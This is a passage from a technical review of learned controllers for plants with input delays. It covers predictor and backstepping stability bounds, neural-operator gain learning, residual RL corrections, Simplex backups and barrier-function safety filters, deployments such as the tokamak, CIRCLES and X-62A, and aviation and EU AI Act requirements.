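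| Gain $K$ | Longest delay without a predictor | Permitted delay error, simple bound | Permitted delay error, exact sine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78 s | 41 s | 71 s |
| 2 | 35 s | 20 s | 33 s |
| 5 | 13 s | 8.2 s | 12 s |
| 10 | 6.6 s | 4.1 s | 6.1 s |

The last column nearly matches the first column of delays. A loop that could tolerate 13 seconds of delay without a predictor can tolerate an error of about 12 seconds in the assumed delay with one, however long the delay is. The predictor removes the part of the delay that the designer knows, but a fast loop remains just as sensitive to the unknown part, which must still fit within roughly the old margin. At a gain of 5 and a delay of 300 seconds, an error of 12 seconds is only 4% of the delay.

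The stable process tolerates larger errors in its parameters. If only the plant's gain is wrong, the condition does not depend on the delay and requires only that the relative error times the size of $\Phi_0$ stay below 1. With $K=5$, the size of $\Phi_0$ is at most 0.95, so the real gain can be up to twice the assumed one. The unstable one-state plant with a predictor tolerated only 20% extra gain.

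If the delay drifts, the designer can estimate it from recorded commands and outputs. Wafi adjusts the model's delay step by step to reduce its prediction error, and proves that the estimate converges to the true delay if it starts close enough, the model is otherwise exact, and the commands vary enough. The proof covers only estimation from a fixed recording, so it does not show that a control loop stays stable while its predictor's delay is changing.

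### Where the bound stops

Calculating the bound requires $\Phi_0$, which a neural policy has only once it is linearized. The result would then hold only for small deviations, and a sticking valve does not respond to small changes in command.

Wafi's figures show how a linear margin could mislead. The study measures the distance between the delayed and undelayed plants with the *ν-gap*, which ranges from 0 to 1. A linear controller that stabilizes one plant with a margin larger than the gap also stabilizes the other. The reported gap is 0.63 at a delay of 50 seconds, and the study's benchmark margin is 0.79. Wafi declines to treat 0.79 as the policy's margin. Doing so would imply that the policy is stable at a delay of 50 seconds, although its tracking had already deteriorated beyond 20 seconds. The paper's Razumikhin condition applies to a neural policy, but in a loop without the predictor.

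For an unstable plant, the problem lies in the Smith predictor itself. Take $\dot X = X + U(t-D)$ and let $\varepsilon$ be the difference between the plant's state and the delayed copy's. Both receive the same commands, so the commands cancel and leave

$$\dot\varepsilon = \varepsilon.$$

No controller can influence $\varepsilon$, and a discrepancy of 0.001 grows to 1 in seven seconds. With the law $U=-2y_f$, the controller's input $y_f$ decays to zero while the plant's state approaches $(1-e^{-D})\,\varepsilon$, which grows without limit.

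A simulation can hide this failure because the plant and its copies can start from identical states. Wafi's unstable plant also diverges slowly, so a discrepancy of 0.001 would take about 18 minutes to grow to 1. Wafi's theorem excludes unstable plants because of this failure, and the paper describes the simulation runs as evidence about the tested cases only.

Predictor feedback avoids the problem because it starts every prediction from the latest measurement, and it could also be placed in front of a neural policy. With an exact model, the plant would behave from time $D$ onward as if the policy were controlling it without delay. A Lyapunov function verified for the delay-free loop would then remain valid, as long as the plant is still inside the certified region when the first command arrives. The verifier would not have to account for commands in transit. Wafi did not test this combination,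 and the guarantee would still depend on an accurate model.

### Learning the gains of a backstepping controller

In the Smith predictor, the network supplies the control law and the model supplies the prediction. A designer can also derive the control law by backstepping and use a network only to calculate it faster. For a spatially distributed plant, backstepping requires solving an integral equation for the gains, and doing so again whenever the plant's parameters change.

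Bhan, Shi and Krstic (2023), in *Neural Operators for Bypassing Gain and Control Computations in PDE Backstepping*, trained a network to go directly from the parameters to the gains. Such a network is called a *neural operator*, because its input and output are whole functions. Their plant is a pipe of length 1 in which the outflow returns at every position $x$ with strength $\beta(x)$. The gains $k(x)$ satisfy

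$$k(x) = -\beta(x) + \int_0^x \beta(x-y)\,k(y)\,dy.$$

They solved this equation for 900 different functions $\beta$ and trained the network on the solutions in one minute. On 100 new functions, the average error in the gains was about 0.5%.

Gains that are slightly wrong leave some of the returning flow uncancelled. If the gains are off by at most $\epsilon$ and $\beta$ never exceeds $B$, the uncancelled strength is at most $(1+B)\epsilon$. A strength of 1 along the whole pipe would put back one unit for every unit that leaves, so a deviation could sustain itself. The theorem requires the strength to stay below $2/e$, or 0.74, which gives

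$$\epsilon < \frac{2}{e\,(1+B)}.$$

For $B=6$, the value used in the examples, the plant is exponentially stable if the gains are off by at most 0.105. Within that limit, the network's error only slows convergence. The proof gives no guarantee for larger errors.

This limit applies to the largest error over every permitted $\beta$, whereas a test set measures the average error over a sample. For a single known $\beta$, a designer can check stability directly by putting the network's gains into the integral equation and calculating the difference between the two sides. This difference is exactly the uncancelled strength, so if it is below 0.74 everywhere, the loop is stable regardless of how the gains were obtained. The check takes one integration and needs no statistics about the network.

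The guarantee is much weaker if the network learns the whole control law, mapping $\beta$ and the state to the command, than if it learns only the gains. An error in the gains multiplies the state, so its effect disappears as the state goes to zero. A network that outputs the command directly may give a small nonzero command even when the state is zero, and the plant then settles only near its target. For $B=6$, the proven bound on the remaining deviation is about 11.5 times the error in the command.

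The proof also covers only starting states much smaller than those in the training data. For $B=6$, the formula gives a limit below 1/16,000 of the training range. This limit is very pessimistic, since the simulated plant settled from larger states, though it still rippled visibly after the exact controller would have brought it to rest. This version needed 50,000 training examples and had an average test error of 3.3%.

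A reinforcement-learning policy also outputs commands directly, but there is no exact control law to compare it with, so $\epsilon$ is undefined in a theorem of this kind.

### Learning the prediction

Predicting the state is the slow step in delay compensation for nonlinear plants. In a 2024 study, Bhan and colleagues compared a numerical predictor with four networks on a simulated five-joint robot arm with a 0.5-second delay, using 25 starting states. In the table, "recurrent" means that the network also had a recurrent part.

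| Predictor | Error on test data (×10⁻⁴) | Tracking error in the loop | Time per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical | none | 0.52 | 8.9 ms |
| Fourier neural operator | 1.5 | 1.01 | 0.31 ms |
| DeepONet | 4.2 | 3.01 | 1.3 ms |
| Fourier, recurrent | 3.0 | 3.50 | 0.45 ms |
| DeepONet, recurrent | 3.3 | 1.58 | 1.4 ms |

All four networks kept the arm stable. The best was about 30 times as fast as the numerical method but had twice its tracking error. The recurrent Fourier network had the second-lowest error on the test data but the highest tracking error, so a good test result does not ensure good control.

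The stability proof relies on a stabilizing control law and the backstepping transformation. The network enters the proof through the difference between the command for the true prediction and the command for the approximate one. The system is guaranteed to settle near the target only while the prediction error stays below some $\epsilon$. The theory shows that a network exists for any desired $\epsilon$, but not that training will find it.

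*Sampling-Horizon Neural Operator Predictors for Nonlinear Control under Delayed Inputs* (Bhan, Quawas and colleagues, 2026) suggests using the test error as an estimate of $\epsilon$. An average error can be small while the worst error is large, so the guarantee may not hold for a controller that relies on this estimate.

Their own contribution is to handle measurements that arrive only at intervals. One network predicts the state's whole path until the next measurement, which requires regular intervals. The other predicts only the state at the start of that path, and the computer continues with the plant's equations. This allows irregular intervals of up to $h$ seconds, but the bound on the error grows by a factor of

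$$e^{C_f(1+C_\kappa)h},$$

where $C_f$ and $C_\kappa$ limit how steeply the plant's equations and the control law respond to changes. For $\dot X = X+U$ with $U=-2X$, the factor is 1.35 at intervals of 0.1 seconds and 20 at intervals of one second.

Both versions made a simulated six-joint arm track a moving target with a delay of 0.2 seconds. The networks took about 1 millisecond per prediction, and the numerical method took about 25 milliseconds. The measurements contained Gaussian noise, which the theorem does not cover.

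If the delay is unknown, the network takes an estimate of it as another input. Bhan and colleagues (2025) prove that the resulting controller is stable over a range of starting states, but only if it can measure the commands in transit. More training can enlarge that range. If the controller can't measure those commands, the first delay estimate must be close to the true delay and the plant must start near its target. Even when it can, the final deviation may grow with the width of the range of possible delays. *Delay compensation of multi-input distinct delay nonlinear systems via neural operators* (2025) extends the approach to several inputs with different delays.

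### Starting reinforcement learning from backstepping

*Neural Operator based Reinforcement Learning for Control of first-order PDEs* (Hu, Qi and Zhang, 2025) uses backstepping as a starting point for training. The delay is inside the plant, where outflow from a pipe returns to position $x$ after $\tau(x)$ seconds. The known backstepping design works only if the slope of $\tau$ stays below 1 wherever $\tau(x)$ is smaller than $x$.

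Hu and colleagues trained a DeepONet to imitate the backstepping controller. They then built copies of it into the actor and the critics of soft actor-critic and trained all the weights with reinforcement learning for 100 episodes, which took about 40 minutes. The policy received the full state and the delayed outflow, so its observation had the Markov property.

They tested it on a delay whose slope reaches almost five times the permitted value. The policy earned more reward than ordinary soft actor-critic and removed the steady error that the ordinary version left. Ordinary soft actor-critic could also run on this plant, so reinforcement learning removed the restriction on the delay, and the backstepping knowledge made the training faster and the result more accurate. When the delay changed slowly enough for backstepping to apply, both learned policies settled the plant sooner and with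 less overshoot than backstepping.

The stability proof no longer applies once training has changed the weights, because the network no longer reproduces the controller it covers, and nothing limits how far the network deviates from that controller. The evidence is also limited, because the reported tests start from a single state inside the training range and use the same plant parameters as the training. A useful further test would vary $\tau$ without giving the policy its new value.

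### Adding a learned correction to a base controller

Other designs keep a conventional controller running and add a network's correction to its command. *Cascaded TD3-PID Hybrid Controller for Quadrotor Trajectory Tracking in Wind Disturbance Environments* (2026) gives the usual reason, that it is still difficult to make a controller robust, stable and practical at the same time with reinforcement learning alone.

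In *ProxFly*, Zhang, Zhang and Mueller (2024) tested the idea on real drones flying close together, where the downwash from one drone pushes the other down and weakens its propellers. The base controller calculates thrust and rotation rates from the position and attitude errors, and a PPO policy adds corrections to both. The policy trained for 15 minutes on a laptop. During training, the large drone's mass varied by up to 50%, and simple random forces replaced a model of the airflow.

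Over three flight tasks, the learned correction reduced the average position error from 15.1 to 10.7 centimetres and the average attitude error from 10.3 to 5.8 degrees. A model-based controller with a detailed aerodynamic model had a slightly smaller position error, 9.8 centimetres, but a larger attitude error, 7.6 degrees. Unlike the learned correction, that controller requires the other drone's position.

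The correction also let the large drone keep flying after the small one landed on it and raised its mass by a third. Zhang and colleagues say the base controller alone would have failed. However, the commands oscillated at high frequency, which could overheat the motors. The oscillation may also indicate high gain and little tolerance for extra delay, but the flights did not include added delay.

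*ProxFly* has no stability proof, and its limit on the correction is too wide to guarantee stability. The policy can change the thrust by up to 10 metres per second squared in either direction, and hovering takes 9.8, so a badly wrong network could cancel all the lift.

Some combined designs have stability proofs. In Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), *Control of UAV quadrotor using reinforcement learning and robust controller*, a robust component limits the effect of disturbances during training, and a Lyapunov proof covers the whole controller. *Robust Optimal Safe and Stability Guaranteeing Reinforcement Learning Control for Quadcopter* (2024) adds a network to a conventional controller that stabilizes the linearized drone, and certifies the two together for thrust and torque errors within stated bounds. Retraining the network would require a new certificate. Both studies report only simulation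 results.

A tighter limit on the correction can protect a base controller without any knowledge of the network. Suppose the base law for $\dot X = X+U$ is $U=-2X$, and the network adds a correction $r$ of size at most $\bar r$. The state then follows $\dot X = -X + r$ and ends up within $\bar r$ of the target whatever correction the network outputs, provided the actuator can deliver the sum of the two commands.

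With a delay of 1.5 seconds and an exact predictor, the same limit holds if the predictor's log of past commands includes the corrections. If the log contains only the base controller's part of each command, a constant correction moves the plant about $8r$ off target instead of $r$, like the unforeseen push in the earlier example.

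## What does a safety-critical system require of a learned controller?

Neither proofs nor tests can yet rule out dangerous failures in most trained networks, so designers of safety-critical systems often add a component that restricts the learned controller while it runs. Regulators accept such backups, but the main aviation standard for machine learning was still a draft in late 2026, and its first version does not cover reinforcement learning.

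### Switching to a backup controller

The Simplex design, which Lui Sha and others developed in the 1990s, pairs the learned controller with a simpler backup with a stability proof. The learned controller normally runs the plant. A monitor checks the state and switches control to the backup before the plant leaves the region from which the backup can recover. The safety proof has to cover the backup, the monitor and the switching logic, but not the learned controller.

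Delay makes it harder to decide when to switch to the backup. The earlier unstable plant, $\dot X = X + U(t-D)$, has a delay of 1.5 seconds and an actuator limit of 5 units. The backup can't cancel the learned controller's commands in transit, so it can stabilize the plant only if $P$, the predicted state when its own first command arrives, is below 5. If the deviation is 2 and nothing is in transit, $P$ is 8.96, so the backup can no longer stabilize the plant. A monitor that compared the measured deviation with 5 would not have switched.

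The monitor should therefore check $P$, which follows the delay-free equation $\dot P = P + U$. If it checks every 0.1 seconds, the learned controller can in the worst case push outward at full strength between two checks, which takes $P$ from 4 to 4.95. A threshold of 4 is just low enough if the prediction is exact. A measurement error of size $n$ shifts the prediction by $4.48n$, so noise requires a lower threshold. A threshold of 3 tolerates errors of up to 0.23, but when no inputs are in transit it corresponds to a measured deviation of only 0.67, which leaves the learned controller little freedom.

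The designer also needs a rule for switching back. If the monitor returns control as soon as $P$ falls below the threshold, the two controllers may alternate indefinitely. A second, lower threshold for switching back makes this less likely.

### Filtering commands with a barrier function

A *safety filter* intervenes more gently than a switch, because it changes a command only as much as safety requires. The designer chooses a function $h$ of the state that is positive in the safe region and zero at its edge. It is a *control barrier function* if some available command always satisfies

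$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha\,h(x),$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive constant. Far from the edge, $h$ may fall quickly. At the edge it may not fall at all. Even if $h$ always falls at the fastest permitted rate, it decays exponentially and never reaches zero.

At each time step, the computer takes the learned controller's command $u_L$ and solves a small optimization problem:

$$\min_u\ \|u-u_L\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha\,h(x).$$

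If $u_L$ satisfies the inequality, it goes to the plant unchanged. Otherwise the plant receives the closest command that does. When the command enters the plant's equations linearly, finding the closest command is a *quadratic program*, which a computer can solve quickly enough for real-time control.

Suppose that $X$ must not exceed 3 in the unstable plant. With $h = 3 - X$ and $\alpha = 1$, the inequality becomes $U \le 3 - 2X$. At $X = 3$ it requires a command of at most −3, the value that exactly cancels the plant's growth. At $X = 0.5$ it allows any command up to 2.

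With a delay of 1.5 seconds, that permission is dangerous. If nothing is in transit, the state will have grown from 0.5 to 2.24 by the time the command arrives, and a push of 2 would then take it past the limit in less than 0.2 seconds. The filter has to use the predicted state $P$ instead, which gives $U \le 3 - 2P = -1.48$. Since $P$ follows the delay-free equation, the usual proof applies to $P$, and $X$ takes the same values as $P$ 1.5 seconds later. The filter cannot affect the state during the first 1.5 seconds, so the commands already in transit when it starts must be safe.

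The same problem appears when the controller works in discrete steps. The usual condition then compares $h$ now with $h$ one step later, and a command still in transit affects neither value. *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (Paredes Salazar, Usevitch and Goel, 2025) extends the prediction far enough ahead for the command to affect $h$. It demonstrates the method on a point mass with delayed commands and on a bicopter, an aircraft with two rotors.

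A barrier-function filter keeps the plant within a limit, but it doesn't make the plant settle. A badly trained policy could push against the limit forever, and the filter would keep correcting it.

### Actuator limits and a wrong delay

In a March 2026 paper, Kiss and colleagues address two weaknesses of such filters. One is that the optimization may have no solution. In the example above, the filter requires a command of −3 at the edge. An actuator that can deliver only 2 units cannot supply it, so the filter would fail when the plant needs it.

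Kiss and colleagues let the filter adjust the command's rate of change instead of the command itself. The actuator limit then becomes a second barrier function, and they derive a test for whether the two conditions can hold together. Conflicts arise when one condition requires the command to rise and the other requires it to fall. In cruise control, this can happen during braking, when the gap calls for harder braking than the limit permits. To make such conflicts rarer, they include the braking distance in the safe gap:

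$$h = g - 1.8\,v - \frac{(v_L - v)^2}{2\times 1.96} - 3.$$

Here $g$ is the gap in metres, $v$ the car's speed, $v_L$ the speed of the car in front and 1.96 the acceleration limit in metres per second squared. A car that is closing in fast has to start braking earlier.

The other weakness is prediction error, for example from a wrong delay. If the predicted state is wrong by at most $\delta_x$, the command's rate of change is wrong by at most

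$$\delta = (L_\phi + L_q)\,\delta_x,$$

where $L_\phi$ and $L_q$ measure how steeply the ordinary controller and the filter respond to the state. To compensate, the filter requires $\dot h$ to exceed the usual bound by an extra amount,

$$r = \mu(h)\,|b| + \sigma(h)\,b^2,$$

where $b$ is the effect of the filter's correction on $\dot h$. The prediction error can lower $\dot h$ by at most $\delta|b|$, so the state stays safe if $\mu(0)$ is at least $\delta$. Both $\mu$ and $\sigma$ shrink exponentially as $h$ grows, so the filter is cautious near the edge and hardly intervenes elsewhere. If $\delta$ is larger than $\mu(0)$, the theorem gives a weaker result. The state may then cross the edge, but only by a limited amount that grows with the error.

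In the simulated example, a car travels at 20 m/s, 105 metres behind another car moving at a constant 14 m/s. The following car's cruise control is set to 24 m/s, and commands take 1.2 seconds to take effect.

| Filter | Assumed delay | Gap limit | Acceleration limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the current state | none | broken | broken |
| Uses the predicted state | 1.2 s (correct) | kept | kept |
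| Uses the predicted state | 0.6 s | broken | not reported as broken |
| Uses the predicted state, with the extra term | 0.6 s | kept | kept |

The last row is encouraging, because the filter worked with a delay twice as long as it assumed. But Kiss and colleagues give no value for $\delta$, so it isn't clear whether the theorem guaranteed this result. The simulation also had no sensor noise, and the car in front never changed speed. If that car braked at 5 metres per second squared during the 1.2 seconds, the gap would end up 3.6 metres shorter than predicted, even if the delay were known perfectly. That is more than the 3 metres the formula reserves at standstill.

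The ordinary controller in the example was a proportional law. If a learned policy replaced it, $L_\phi$ would depend on the network's slope, and a steep network would turn a small prediction error into a large $\delta$. Bounding the network's slope, which reduces the effect of sensor noise, should therefore also make a filter easier to design.

### Learned controllers on real machines

Three well-known deployments kept a conventional controller or a human pilot in place alongside the learned policy.

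In 2022, DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne reported that a network trained by reinforcement learning had controlled the plasma in a *tokamak*, a ring-shaped fusion device that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields. The network set the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second. It trained entirely in a simulator that modelled delays, measurement noise and voltage offsets, and varied uncertain plasma parameters. Training episodes ended if they reached undesirable conditions, which taught the network to avoid those conditions.

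On the real tokamak, a conventional controller formed the plasma and then handed over to the network. The network held several different plasma shapes, and in one experiment it kept two separate plasmas at once. In 2023, the researchers acknowledged that reinforcement learning still had significant drawbacks compared with traditional feedback control, including steady errors. An improved version reduced the shape error by up to 65% in simulation, and experiments on the tokamak supported the result. Each experiment lasts only a few seconds, and this small device can tolerate losing the plasma, but the same failure could damage a large fusion reactor.

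The CIRCLES research consortium tested learned traffic smoothing with 100 cars on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee, in November 2022. The policies were trained in simulations built from speeds recorded on the same freeway. In most of the cars, the policy only set the target speed and following gap for the factory-fitted cruise control, which still measured the distance to the car in front and operated the engine and brakes. The manufacturer's controller therefore handled the fast control loop, where delay and sensor noise are most dangerous. A driver could also take over.

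The researchers estimated fuel savings of 15% to 20% in the traffic around the controlled cars. This estimate is weaker evidence than a simulation with and without the controller, because traffic differs from day to day. The test also had no backstepping controller, so we can't use it to determine whether PPO or backstepping works better on a congested freeway.

The third machine is the X-62A, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test flight software. According to DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, the aircraft made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023 with software that included learned policies. That September, it flew mock dogfights against a crewed F-16, coming as close as 2,000 feet. Safety pilots on board could switch off the learned controller but never had to during the dogfights. The aircraft also has automatic limits that return control to its conventional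 flight-control system.

The flights showed that a learned policy can fly a fast jet near another aircraft, but they provide much less evidence about its failure rate. The engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the 21 flights, so these were not repeated tests of one controller. DARPA also did not publish tracking errors or the delay the policies could tolerate.

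### What standards bodies ask for

In conventional avionics, engineers can trace each piece of code back to a requirement. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE to the US aviation regulator, explains that engineers cannot do this directly with machine learning, because the training process produces the detailed design. No single weight in a PPO policy corresponds to a requirement such as a maximum overshoot, whereas an auditor can repeat the calculation that gives a backstepping gain.

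ARP6983/ED-324 is the joint SAE and EUROCAE standard for developing aircraft systems that use machine learning. Its first issue covers only supervised learning, where a network learns from examples with known answers, and only networks that stop learning before they enter service. It also excludes the two strictest development assurance levels, A and B. The levels run from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for functions with no effect on safety. A flight controller trained by reinforcement learning would be outside the standard because of its training method, and also because a controller whose failure could cause a crash is normally level A.

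Existing aviation guidance allows one of two independent functions to meet a lower assurance level if the other meets the higher one, so a learned controller with an independent level A backup might qualify for level C. The restriction to supervised learning would still exclude a PPO policy, but not necessarily the networks that Bhan and colleagues trained to calculate backstepping gains, because those learned from solved equations.

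In August 2025, the committee planned to publish the first issue in June 2026 and to cover reinforcement learning in the second. EUROCAE's page for its AI working group, *WG-114*, now lists 31 December 2026 as the target for the first issue. A separate report on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning is targeted for 30 June 2027, so a standard that covers controllers trained this way will probably be finished later than that.

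The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is working on its own requirements. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) asks for evidence that a system performs its function safely within a declared operational domain, including under abnormal and extreme conditions. It also asks for robustness tests, a realistic role for the human operator and monitoring after deployment. For these controllers, the declared domain would presumably have to include the range of delays, the noise level and the actuator limits.

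EASA has published final guidance for systems that assist or cooperate with people. In June 2026, it released a draft that adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate without a human present (EASA, 2026). Its formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, would turn the general principles into detailed specifications. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, a second proposal should apply them to the rules for each area of aviation.

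In industrial equipment, control systems that must respond correctly to prevent harm fall under *functional safety*. ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies, published a technical report on AI in functional safety, ISO/IEC TR 5469, in January 2024. It sorts AI technology into three classes, according to whether existing safety standards can cover it fully, only with additional measures, or not at all. The additional measures include a supervisor that keeps the system's behaviour within limits, as a safety filter does, and a switch to a backup, as in a Simplex design. Technical reports contain no binding requirements, and the two bodies have been developing a specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to follow the report.

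| Document | Status | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 2 | Published March 2024, guidance only | Not covered |
| EASA Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Draft, comments closed 12 August 2026 | Covered |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Proposal of November 2025 | To be added later |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft, target 31 December 2026 | Left to the second issue |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published January 2024, no requirements | No separate rules |

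### The EU's rules for safety components

The EU's AI Act puts strict requirements on "high-risk" systems, which include many AI safety components. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these requirements and changed the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used only for convenience or performance functions unrelated to safety does not qualify.

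Calling a learned reactor controller a performance optimizer would not exempt it from the Act's rules, because it would still be a safety component if its failure could injure someone. If a proven safety filter catches every dangerous command, the designer might argue that only the filter is a safety component, but the Act's text doesn't settle this. A controller that follows only rules written by people is generally not an AI system under the Act, so most derived controllers face only the ordinary safety rules for their product.

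The start date depends on the plant:

| Learned safety component in | Main rules | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Road traffic management | AI Act directly | 2 December 2027 |
| Pressure equipment that needs outside assessment | AI Act directly | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery | Machinery Regulation, with AI requirements still to be written | By 2 August 2028 |
| Cars and aircraft | Their own safety laws, which must take the AI Act into account | No single date |

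The change for machinery is controversial. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) describes a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognize a person and leaves no record that could explain why. Ståhl and Romani object that workers have to wait for the European Commission to write the safeguards. If the Commission meets its deadline, the safeguards will apply to machinery no later than to other products, but until it writes them, manufacturers won't know the exact requirements.

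*Article 15* of the EU AI Act, as reproduced by the European Commission, requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example through backup or fail-safe plans. Manufacturers must also declare the system's accuracy. The article sets no delay margin, noise level or failure rate.

Technical standards are supposed to supply such details. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the harmonized standards for high-risk systems has appeared, and it covers quality management. A manufacturer therefore still has no official test of whether a learned controller is robust enough.

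### Which demands can each controller meet?

A stability proof meets some of these demands directly, but it is only part of the evidence an authority would need.

| Demand | Model-based controller with a proof | Learned controller |
|---|---|---|
| Design traceable to requirements | Yes, from the equations to the gains | Only for the policy as a whole |
| Robustness over a declared range | Proved within calculated margins | Mostly tested, proved for some small systems |
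| Evidence that the model matches the plant | Not supplied by the proof | Not supplied by training |
| Sensor faults and actuator limits | Covered only if the theorem includes them | Covered only if training or a verifier includes them |
| Safe behaviour after a failure | Needs a separate backup | Needs a separate backup or filter |
| Correct software and hardware | Needs separate checks | Needs separate checks |
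| Monitoring in service | Can compare predictions with measurements | Needs an added model or monitor |

*Monitoring* is easier with predictor feedback because the controller already predicts the state one delay ahead, and the computer can later compare that prediction with the measurement. A growing difference may mean that the delay or a parameter has changed, or that a sensor has failed. A learned controller with a predictive safety filter can use the same comparison.

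Developers also have to connect the separate pieces of evidence in a safety argument. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts an existing method for building these arguments to reinforcement learning, and applies it to a wheeled vehicle that has to reach a goal without colliding. An assessor can use such an argument to see which claims depend on the simulator, but it can't replace a missing stability proof. Alves Neto lists stability certification among the open problems for reinforcement learning under delay.

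A filter or a backup lets the designer prove that a plant stays within its limits without analysing the policy. The proof depends on the plant's equations, the delay and the measurement error, so the designer has to establish all three as carefully as for a model-based controller.
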